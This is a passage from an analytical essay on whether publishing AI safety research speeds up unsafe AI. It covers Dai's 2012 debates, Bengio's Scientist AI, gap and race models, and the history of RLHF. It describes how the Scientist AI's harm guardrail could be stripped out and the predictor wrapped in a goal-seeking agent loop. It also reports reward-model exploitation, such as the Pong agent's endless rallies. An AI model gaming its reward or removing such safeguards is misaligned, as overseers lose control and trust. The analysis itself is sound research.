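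Researchers could also try to make hidden problems visible instead of solving visible ones. But Dai noted that once a hidden problem becomes visible, solving it may also hasten deployment, and can then do more harm than good if other problems remain hidden. A researcher might therefore have to stop working on a problem just when others begin to take it seriously.

### A field that is hard to stop

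Dai had worried for much longer that public safety research would lead people towards dangerous work. In online discussions with Muehlhauser and others in 2012, he gave two reasons why the institute could not just choose a few safe problems and study them openly.

His first reason was that it's hard to tell in advance whether a problem is safe, and hard to slow research down once it has momentum. For example, he had become concerned that decision theory might be dangerous, but wrote that he was "having trouble getting even myself to stop". In another discussion, he said he had mostly stopped because the work seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. The only safe topics he could still see were ethics and the study of how philosophy makes progress, and he did not think extra money or people would help much with those.

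His other reason was that the problems are connected. A researcher might start with an apparently harmless question, such as how to derive an AI's goals from what people would want after more reflection. Answering it requires knowing what a preference is. That leads to decision theory, which seems to require an understanding of logical uncertainty. Without deciding to work on something dangerous, the researcher has moved from the problems Muehlhauser called "safe AI goals" to those he thought would mostly help unfriendly AI.

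In Dai's view, careful recruitment would not prevent this for long. The institute might choose its first researchers for their caution, but as they publish, their papers attract others who find the problems interesting and want to build academic reputations. Some of them may publish or leak results that the first group would have kept private. In 2013, when MIRI was putting more effort into mathematical research, Dai asked how it would get everyone to stop if it later concluded that the field was producing too much unwanted capability work.

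In 2012 Muehlhauser said that he, Yudkowsky and many others agreed with both of Dai's reasons for worrying. This puzzled Dai more, because the institute was already supporting research associates who could publish openly.

Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, questioned whether it would make much difference if a few people stopped thinking about decision theory. Dai replied that those few were a large share of the people trying to get decision theory right for AI, so their choices might matter more than Nesov assumed. That was a reasonable answer in 2012, but in a large field one person's decision to stop has little effect, because others are likely to do the same work. Dai wanted to prevent the field from growing that large, because by then nobody can stop it.

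The unsafe project gains trained people and a list of good questions, so withholding individual results does little to prevent this. Nesov suggested encouraging open work while the theory was too weak to be dangerous, then moving to a closed project. Dai answered that the institute would have to stop encouraging open research well before the closed project began. How much earlier would depend on the size of the field, how easily researchers drift from safe to unsafe problems, and how much influence the institute still had over them.

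Dai's account is plausible, but his evidence was mostly his own experience and his reading of how research communities behave. He did not show that anyone had moved from safety work to building dangerous AI. He also assumed that the field would not have grown without the institute's encouragement. That assumption was more believable for timeless decision theory in 2012 than for a topic that universities and companies had their own reasons to study.

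### Reuse without the safeguard

Some safety researchers hope to build whole systems rather than supply theories or methods. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose one such system, Scientist AI, which is a useful test case for whether someone could turn a safe system into an unsafe one.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. The Scientist AI they proposed would have the intelligence but not the goals, and it could only report probabilities. It would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It would keep no memory between questions, because an agent needs a lasting record of its goals and situation.

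*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a predictor that estimates the probability that statement y is true in context x, written Q(y | x). The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Most text enters the data as "someone claimed X" rather than as X. This is meant to make the predictor explain what people say, including when they express goals, without imitating them.

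An agent can be little more than such a predictor inside a loop. Suppose somebody wants to bring about an event G. A short program could list possible actions and score each one as follows:

V(a) = Q(G | x, do(a))

In this notation, x describes the current situation and do(a) means that somebody takes action a. If three actions have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the program takes the third, adds the result to x, and starts again. The program is essentially Dewey's observation-utility maximizer, with a utility of 1 for every history in which G happens and 0 for all others. The predictor supplies the probabilities, and the person who wrote the loop supplies the goal and the means to act.

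Bengio and colleagues themselves warned that a user could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers with external software, and feed new observations back in. They noted that this might happen inadvertently. They also warned that someone could misuse the answers directly, for example to design a biological weapon or write propaganda.

Their main technical remedy is a guardrail, a check on whether an answer would cause harm. In the 2026 version, the designers name a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the software obtains estimates of the probability of H with and without the release. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the probability of H from 0.1% to 0.4%, the log-odds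 would rise by about 1.39, so with α set to 1 the software would withhold the answer.

The guardrail uses the predictor's estimates, but the rule is in the surrounding software. Anyone who controls that software, such as a thief or a careless licensee, can raise α or delete the rule without retraining anything, and the predictor will work exactly as before.

The formal safety argument does not cover a predictor without a guardrail, because Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as dangerous only if it raises the risk of H too far *with the guardrail in place*. They prove that the probability of training such a predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors with about the same training error, and C limits how much training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that both numbers are small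 enough for the result to be reassuring.

They say that their argument does not cover human misuse, adversarial queries or the safety of agents built on the predictor, and that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, repeats the warning about misuse and agents and adds that LawZero's current research is moving towards agentic extensions. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio described non-agentic AI as perhaps "a path towards building agents that will be safe". So LawZero may well be among the first to put the predictor inside an agent, though with safeguards.

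Control over the trained system would block reuse by others. LawZero or a partner could keep the guardrail in place by running the predictor on its own computers and letting people send it questions. Users might still try to hide a harmful plan in a series of innocent-looking questions, but they could not remove the guardrail unless they obtained the trained model. Bengio and colleagues accepted that technical measures would not be enough and also called for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties.

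LawZero has been open about the design. Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2025 proposal to persuade researchers, developers and policymakers to choose a safer path, which would have been hard to do in secret. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that LawZero planned to start with open-source models and expand through partnerships with governments or other research institutions. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying he wants to demonstrate the method, then convince donors, governments or AI labs to pay for training at the scale of frontier models.

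For now, the published papers give an unsafe project fairly little help. Bengio and colleagues describe what the step that turns text into labelled claims must achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm for it, so the project would have to invent one and then pay for the training. A successful demonstration would change this, because it would show that the approach works and probably reveal much of how to do it.

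The possible harm also depends on how much better the predictor is than existing models, since people can already build agents around ordinary language models. Bengio and colleagues expected their approach to need much less real-world data. Their analogy was Go, whose rules fit on a page even though playing well is extremely hard. A system that has learned the rules of its environment can generate its own practice examples. If this also works for the real world, the capability spillover would be large. But they acknowledged that researchers had tried the inference methods only on short theories in particular domains and had not yet shown that these methods scale.

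LawZero says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in the Scientist AI. This may be true of the predictor itself, because a deceptive predictor would have to give inaccurate answers. But if someone else built an agent from the predictor without a guardrail, more accurate predictions would make that agent better at achieving its goal, even if that goal was harmful.

Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple, Bengio and others, has a similar weakness but would be harder to exploit in some cases. It combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether a system meets the specification. Someone who obtained the world model could use it without the specification or the verifier. But a verified system that controls one power grid, for example, would be of little use for anything else. The Scientist AI is more valuable to steal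 because it is meant to answer questions about almost any subject.

The Scientist AI could also lead companies to deploy agents sooner. Bengio and colleagues propose it as a guardrail that would check the actions of other companies' agents, so that the agents could be deployed safely. A company that had held back an agent might release it once the guardrail was available. That would be good if the guardrail worked, but Bengio and colleagues wrote that more research was needed to find out whether it would be reliable, especially with an agent that hides its goals.

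### The objection from different architectures

Unsafe projects may use such different methods that results about safe designs are of no use to them. Muehlhauser himself made a similar point in a 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, published as a transcript by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2014). He thought the fastest route to highly capable AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Someone thinking about safety from the beginning would choose a very different architecture, he said, just as engineers design autopilot software differently from ordinary programs because they need guarantees about its behaviour.

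This is a serious difficulty for the acceleration claim he had made two years earlier. If developers can reach dangerous AI by combining methods that already work, they don't need a theory of safe self-modification or a repaired decision theory, and publishing one would not save them much time. Soares also argued that human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding how it worked, so engineers might build intelligent systems by trial and error, without the concepts MIRI was trying to clarify. Most of today's leading systems are large neural networks whose workings their developers understand poorly. They are much closer to Muehlhauser's kluge than to the transparent designs on his list.

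The objection is stronger for whole architectures than for components. Yudkowsky said in the same conversation that the builders of a Friendly AI might be able to take individual pieces from a big conglomerate of AI programs, even though they probably couldn't add a friendly architecture on top of the whole. He was comfortable, for example, using ordinary statistical learning for vision. The builders of a kluge can also take pieces from a Friendly AI design. They have no use for a rule that every part must be transparent, but they would welcome a faster approximation to Bayesian reasoning, wherever it came from.

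It also gives only limited protection against research momentum. A mathematician who has spent years on Löb's theorem can't immediately improve a neural network, but can learn to. The Scientist AI's different architecture doesn't prevent anyone from building an agent around the finished predictor, though it may make them less likely to bother if they can get an agent sooner from an existing language model. In the short term, the difference in architecture is small, because Bengio and colleagues plan to make their first guardrails by fine-tuning such models.

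Two of the other participants in the 2013 conversation doubted that safety required a separate architecture. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was sceptical that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained a vision module that nobody fully understood. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, suggested that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add the results. He also suggested that building safety in from the start takes less technical work but much more effort to persuade developers.

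If Steinhardt is right, progress in safety research weakens the objection. Steinhardt's remarks imply that the best methods will be ones developers can add to existing systems. Careless developers will be able to use these methods as easily as careful ones. The check against reward hacking that Opryshko and colleagues built is an early example, since it works with standard learning algorithms. A company could use such a method to make its system reliable enough to sell without removing its other dangers.

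## How to weigh the two effects

A safety result can bring both safe and unsafe AI closer, so anyone deciding whether to produce or publish it has to compare the two effects. A simple model with invented numbers shows what they would need to know.

### A model with two dates

Suppose developers will know how to build highly capable AI in C years, and researchers will know how to make it safe in S years. Unsafe AI becomes possible after C years, but safe AI requires both kinds of knowledge, so it becomes possible at the later of the two dates. If S is larger than C, there is a dangerous gap of S − C years during which people can build an unsafe AI but not a safe one. Otherwise, there is no gap.

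Now suppose that a new result brings capability forward by c years and safety knowledge forward by s years. The gap becomes:

(S − s) − (C − c) = (S − C) − (s − c)

The result therefore narrows the gap only if s is larger than c. With C = 20 and S = 26, two different results have opposite effects:

| Case | Unsafe AI possible in year | Safe AI possible in year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new result | 20 | 26 | 6 years |
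| c = 1, s = 3 | 19 | 23 | 4 years |
| c = 3, s = 1 | 17 | 25 | 8 years |

Both results speed up both kinds of AI, as Muehlhauser expected most work on safe architectures to do, but only the result in the last row widens the gap. To show that a result does more harm than good, one has to argue that c is larger than s. Muehlhauser's acceleration claim may imply this, but he did not estimate either number.

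In the model, the necessity claim is about S. If nobody works on safe architectures, S never arrives and the gap never closes. This is a strong reason to have a research field but a weak defence of any one paper, because safe AI may depend on the field as a whole even though some individual results have a c larger than their s.

The model leaves out four possibilities that can change the answer. Others may soon find the result anyway, developers may ignore it, the years before C may be valuable in themselves, and the result may help several competing projects at once.

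### Results that others would soon find

If another group would find the same result d years later, publishing it now cannot bring either date forward by more than d years. For example, the helpful result in the table has c = 1 and s = 3. If others would find it in two years, s falls to 2 and the gap shrinks to 5 years instead of 4. If they would find it in one year, c and s are both at most 1, and the benefit may disappear. The same limit applies to the harmful result, so publishing matters little either way when others would soon find the same result.

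Rediscovery may not limit c and s equally. Many companies are looking for techniques that make their products more capable, while far fewer people are trying to prove that an agent will keep its goals. If a result helps with both, companies might soon have found the capability part on their own, while the safety part might have taken years to find. Publication would then mainly bring S forward.

The harm from publishing also depends on timing. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered the case in which dangerous AI is still far away. What developers discover now may have spread widely by the final stage of the AI race even if they try to keep it secret, so publishing early does less harm than publishing late.

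This reasoning is convenient for researchers who want to publish, but Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, would accept only part of it. They studied research that people could misuse, and they agreed that publication matters less if would-be attackers can discover the same thing themselves. But they didn't think researchers should justify publishing by saying that another research group will publish soon. Suppose ten groups have the same dangerous result. If each assumes that one of the other nine will release it, all ten will conclude that publishing does no harm, although together they could have kept it private. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do.

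That is a good rule for a field whose members influence one another, but it is less useful for predicting a single paper's effect. If a rival is certain to publish the same result next month and nobody can persuade it otherwise, withholding the paper delays unsafe AI by at most a month.

### Results that developers ignore

A safety method brings safe AI closer only if developers of advanced AI use it. If the probability that they do is q, the method narrows the gap by an average of q × s − c years. Only s is multiplied by q, because developers will use whatever makes their systems more capable even if they ignore the rest. With s = 3 and c = 1, the method helps on average only if q is above one third. If q is one quarter, the gap widens by an average of three months.

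Developers may reject a method because it makes the AI too slow or takes too long to add. Bostrom gave the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. He also imagined a control method that takes six more months to design, build and test once the rest of the AI works. A developer with a long lead could accept either drawback. A developer with a rival close behind might lose the lead to somebody less careful, so the method's q would depend on how close the race is.

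Shevlane and Dafoe treated the adoption of fixes as one of the main factors in whether publication helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing a software flaw after warning the software's maker tends to help defenders, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. No cheap remedy existed, and owners around the world would have had to replace their locks one building at a time.

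Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse often resembles the locks. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can change. Detection software might help, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

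This conclusion doesn't transfer directly to safety results, because it concerns deliberate misuse, in which the attacker and the defender are different people. Unsafe AI in the 2011 sense could easily come from a developer who means no harm. Shevlane and Dafoe discussed such cases briefly in an appendix, where careless users take the place of attackers and an important remedy is to fix the technology itself. A safety result may be such a fix, in which case the developer who might use it carelessly is also the one who needs it.

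Their account of who gains from publication is more directly useful. They placed the main beneficiaries in a "Goldilocks zone" of people skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A new insight mostly helps strong groups that nearly found it themselves. Code helps weaker groups, because a strong group could rebuild it from the paper. A trained model helps people who can't afford the training. A safety team can therefore change c by choosing which of these to release, without changing its research. But omitting the code may also lower q, because careful developers with few engineers would find the method harder to use.

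### The value of the years before capability arrives

Suppose a result has c = 2 and s = 2. The gap stays at six years, so the result is neutral under the model. However, unsafe AI becomes possible in year 18 instead of year 20, so people have two fewer years to prepare.

*Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* separates this concern from the question of which technology comes first. If people are already working to reduce a risk, more of that work will be done by a later deadline, even if the order of the technologies stays the same. Bostrom mentioned improvements in institutions, international coordination, research methods and human cognitive ability. He also thought the AI safety field was probably growing faster than the capability field at the time. If that growth would continue regardless, a delay would give safety a larger share of the total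 effort.

Delay also has downsides. Bostrom pointed out that advanced AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so an earlier arrival could reduce the time we are exposed to those risks. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, and some of those people might have lived if a safe and very capable AI had arrived in time. Someone who gives great weight to people alive today will therefore value delay less than someone who cares equally about all future generations. Bostrom thought these effects were fairly weak for openness, because he expected slightly more openness to change the pace of AI development only modestly.

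Soares put much more weight on calendar time. In *A note about differential technological development*, he rejected a common defence of safety research, that it does good overall because it advances alignment (making an AI's goals fit what people want) more than capabilities. His toy example assumes that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of those into five-year pieces and work on many at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them.

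If highly capable AI is 26 years away, researchers who begin all four long pieces now will finish with a year to spare. But if a result completes all 900 person-years of divisible work and brings capability forward by two years, capable AI will arrive in 24 years, while the long pieces will still take 25. That leaves a dangerous gap of one year, even though the result completed 90% of the work on alignment.

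Soares's example is consistent with the rule that s must exceed c, and it shows that researchers can easily measure s wrongly. In the model, s is the number of years by which the *last* necessary piece of safety knowledge arrives sooner. In the example, s is zero because the result doesn't shorten the 25-year pieces. Soares expected theoretical research on how minds and optimization work to need long sequences of steps, and observations of existing systems to be easier to divide.

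Readers of his post challenged this picture. One argued that large teams can speed up engineering far more than mathematics, as technical progress during wars suggests. The reply was that engineers can divide a problem once somebody has specified it, and that alignment had not reached this stage. Another reader asked whether capability research has long sequences of its own. If it does, and a safety result speeds up only the divisible part, the result may not bring C forward at all.

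A third objection is that alignment may not need the four long pieces. Researchers might manage with practical methods that keep each generation of AI safe, then use those systems to help make the next generation safe. They then wouldn't need a complete theory before capable AI arrives, and losing two years might not be fatal. This seems to me the most important objection, because it would reverse the conclusion about a lot of practical work.

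Nobody has measured how much of alignment research comes in long, indivisible pieces, and Soares invented his numbers for illustration.

The balance could also change if AI systems do the research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers cases in which limits on dividing up research slow or prevent an explosion of technological growth after automation. Such limits would delay capability as well as safety. But the article also notes that AI systems doing research might develop better judgement much more quickly than humans do, which could shorten the long pieces of research that can't be divided.

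### Several projects at once

The gap model includes only the number of years, but the danger also depends on how many projects could launch an unsafe AI in those years. Suppose one project becomes capable in year 20, its rival in year 25, and safety knowledge arrives in year 26. The leader spends six years in the gap and the rival spends one, for a total of seven project-years of danger. Now suppose somebody publishes the helpful result from the table. The leader becomes capable in year 19, and so does the rival, because the result supplied what it lacked. Safety knowledge arrives in year 23. The gap has narrowed from six years to four, but both projects now spend four years in it, so the total has risen to eight project-years.

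There are many possible rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were presumably far from the frontier, but a published method could bring some closer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a coordinated pause becomes harder as more groups become capable of frontier development.

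Bostrom's main worry about openness was that it makes the final stage of the AI race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data. The leader then can't stop for six months to install a control method without giving up its lead. With enough rivals near the frontier, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

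Bostrom was mostly discussing openness about algorithms, scientific ideas and source code. He thought openness about safety techniques was "unambiguously good", provided that it did not spill over too much into the other kinds. That condition excludes the spillover that the acceleration claim is about. But Bostrom also gave a reason to expect s to benefit more than c from outside scrutiny. Developers get objective feedback when they overestimate what their AI can do, but they can more easily fool themselves about its safety, so they need outside critics more for safety.

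Publication can also change how rivals behave by revealing how close they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states competing to build a dangerous technology. Each state starts with some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety reduces performance one for one, so a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety level. State 1 wins with this probability:

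P(1 wins) = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. If state 1 leads by 0.1, it wins about 52% of the time when m is 1 and about 65% of the time when m is 6. The winner then uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. If it fails, the disaster hurts both states equally. A state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory at 1 − η, where η is the enmity between them.

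Emery-Xu and colleagues compared situations in which neither state knows either state's capability (complete ignorance), each knows only its own (private knowledge), and both know both (public knowledge). Complete ignorance was never more dangerous than private knowledge. Whether public knowledge was safer than private knowledge depended on m. With η at 0.9 and the range of capabilities they plotted, it was safer when m was below 6 and more dangerous when m was above 6.

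In the extreme case, m is so large that the better performer always wins. If both capabilities are also public, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster, while a lead of only 0.09 gives a 90% chance. A leader ahead by at least 0.9 takes no risk. Public knowledge of capabilities therefore reduces risk-taking when rivals are far apart and increases it when they are close. When m is low, cutting safety adds little to the chance of winning, so even close rivals have less reason to do it.

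The result qualifies an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which public knowledge of capabilities made a race between bitter rivals more dangerous. That model assumed the best performer always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents the newer analysis, with AI as its main example.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented that race. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States how advanced the Soviet Union was and led it to speed up its own satellite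 programme. These cases don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues had no measurement of m for either race.

The information in this model is about capabilities. A safety result might instead let a state get the same safety with less loss of performance, but the model holds that trade-off fixed. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is closer to the gap model because it studies when states deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A published result that helps it catch up could therefore lead it to use the technology. But sharing can also discourage racing. In the model from *The IAEA Solution*, a leader can sometimes offer its rival other technical discoveries in return for a promise not to pursue a dangerous one.

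The race model does apply to safety papers that reveal what a developer's system can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that even the results of safety tests may spread dangerous capabilities or speed up their development. It suggests that developers could report only that a system has passed a threshold, set high enough to avoid giving away detail.

### The risk of never succeeding

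So far S has been a definite number of years, but researchers may never learn how to build a safe AI. Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai argued about this possibility in 2012. Both thought that a direct attempt to build Friendly AI had only a tiny chance of succeeding before an unfriendly project did. Dai could not see why Nesov still wanted to encourage open research on Friendly AI, and Nesov answered that a tiny chance was worth increasing.

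He distinguished the risk of catastrophe within a given number of years from the risk that nobody ever builds a Friendly AI. For example, research could make an unfriendly AI more likely in the next twenty years but a good outcome more likely in the end. From memory, he put the risk of never succeeding at about 95% if people worked on the problem before whole brain emulation arrived, and 97% if they didn't. On those figures, early research raises the chance of eventual success from 3% to 5%.

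Dai replied that he too cared about the chance of eventual success, but that Nesov was considering only one way to achieve it. People might first develop whole brain emulation or find ways to increase human intelligence, which would put them in a much better position to make AI safe. Open research on Friendly AI could make unfriendly AI arrive sooner, leaving too little time for either.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let p be the chance that the direct route succeeds, and r the chance that another route succeeds if the direct one fails. The total chance of success is:

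p + (1 − p) × r

Suppose the direct route's chance of success, p, is 1% without open research and 3% with it, and the other routes' chance, r, is 20%. The total is 20.8% without the research and 22.4% with it if r stays the same. But if the research lowers r by 1.6 percentage points, to about 18.4%, the total falls back to 20.8% even though p has tripled.

Nesov agreed that people should sacrifice the direct route to protect the other routes if those had a much better chance. But he thought their chance was tiny too, mainly because the danger from unfriendly AI would keep growing while people waited. If r starts at 2%, the total is 2.98% without open research and at least 3% with it, even if r drops to zero. Nesov and Dai could therefore agree on everything about the research and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagreed about the other routes' chances.

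Another participant objected to accepting a predictable loss soon for an uncertain gain much later. He thought such trades usually look foolish afterwards, and wanted researchers to stop until they had reached agreement with Dai and other doubters. Nesov preferred to postpone any decision to give up on the direct route until people understood the problem better, as long as waiting did not do too much harm.

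The formula also assumes that the other routes remain open after the direct one fails. If it fails because somebody launches an unfriendly AI, those routes close too, so r has to include the chance that people survive long enough to try again. The same calculation applies to the route MIRI now favours, an international halt to frontier AI research. A safety result that brings capability forward by a year leaves governments a year less to negotiate the halt, and anyone who thinks the negotiations might succeed should count the lost year against the result.

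## Learning from human feedback: a published safety method that became a commercial one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the best-documented test of the acceleration claim. Researchers who worried about advanced AI developed it to give AI systems goals that nobody knows how to write down. They published it in 2017, and by January 2022 OpenAI was using it in its commercial language models. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers, defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), and readers argued with him about how much it had sped up AI.

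### How the method works

It is hard to write a formula that tells a simulated robot what a good backflip is, but anyone can watch two attempts and say which looks better. RLHF uses such comparisons in place of the formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. The reward comes from a neural network called the reward model.
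2. The program shows a person pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour. The person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

The reward model gives a number to each moment in a clip. If the totals for two clips are r₁ and r₂, it predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with this probability:

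P(1 preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Chess rating systems likewise use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one will beat the other.

The program fits the reward model by minimizing the sum of −ln P over all the comparisons, where P is the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose. A comparison adds 0.31 to the sum if the model gave that clip 73%, but 1.31 if it gave the clip only 27%, so correcting the worse prediction can reduce the sum more.

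The reward model saves people a great deal of time. An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to score in full. In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

### Robots and Atari games

The agents were trained on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without access to the true reward. People compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward.

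The Atari results were more mixed. After 5,500 human comparisons, the agent still couldn't finish the first level of Qbert. In the driving game Enduro it beat an ordinary reinforcement learner, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips and land upright, a task with no ready-made score, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

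Christiano and colleagues also found that when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of what people wanted. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

### How far this is value learning

Like Dewey's value learner, a system trained with RLHF gets its goal from evidence about what people want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for this kind of training, cites Dewey's paper.

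But a value learner weighs many candidate utility functions, while a reward model is a single best guess. The 2017 program came slightly closer to Dewey's idea because it averaged several reward models and asked people about clips on which those models disagreed. However, the program surrounding the agent chose the questions. The agent had no uncertainty about values to resolve and only learned to get a higher score.

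The second half of RLHF is therefore ordinary reward maximization with a learned reward, which is what Dewey warned about. The Pong agent found a gap between the reward model and human judgement, though it didn't seize its reward channel. A better reward model would have closed that gap.

### InstructGPT

Christiano tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI completed its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the version that mattered commercially, InstructGPT, from OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

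GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps. First, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Second, the contractors ranked four to nine model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt for training a reward model to predict which answers people preferred. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the imitating model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

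A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people have compared. The last step therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the imitating model, and training maximizes the average of this quantity:

r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the imitating model gave it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that a sensible answer has a reward of 2 and has become 20 times as likely as before. It is worth 2 − 0.1 × ln 20, or about 1.70. A strange answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model might have a reward of 2.5, but if it has become a million times as likely, it is worth only about 1.12. (These numbers are invented.)

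The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing to train, about 1.6% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in alignment was then a better use of money than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought.

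That is strong evidence for one part of the acceleration claim, because a safety method improved a product more than a hundredfold increase in size did. But the contractors were judging answers to customers' prompts, about 57% of which asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so the result doesn't mean that the small model had become as capable as one a hundred times larger. The training lowered scores on some standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step. They wanted the tax to be low because developers might not adopt an alignment method that makes their systems worse. A low tax also makes the method attractive to developers who care only about sales.

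InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some respects but not others. In tasks where it should have used only the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it was no less biased. When the prompt asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues, who had trained it to suit whoever used it, thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful.

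### The step to ChatGPT

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers on 27 January 2022, after more than a year of testing. Its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described this as the first time the company's alignment research had gone into its product. It also suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit by rewording prompts. On that account, RLHF mainly removed an obstacle to deployment.

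ChatGPT followed in late 2022. Commenters on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* pieced together how OpenAI had trained the models just before it. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. One commenter quoted a Reuters report on an estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023, faster than any consumer application before it.

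OpenAI could still have released ChatGPT if its staff had kept RLHF secret, since they had developed the method themselves. The case is therefore better evidence about *doing* commercially useful safety research than about publishing it. Publication mattered for OpenAI's competitors, who could learn the method from the papers.

### Christiano's defence

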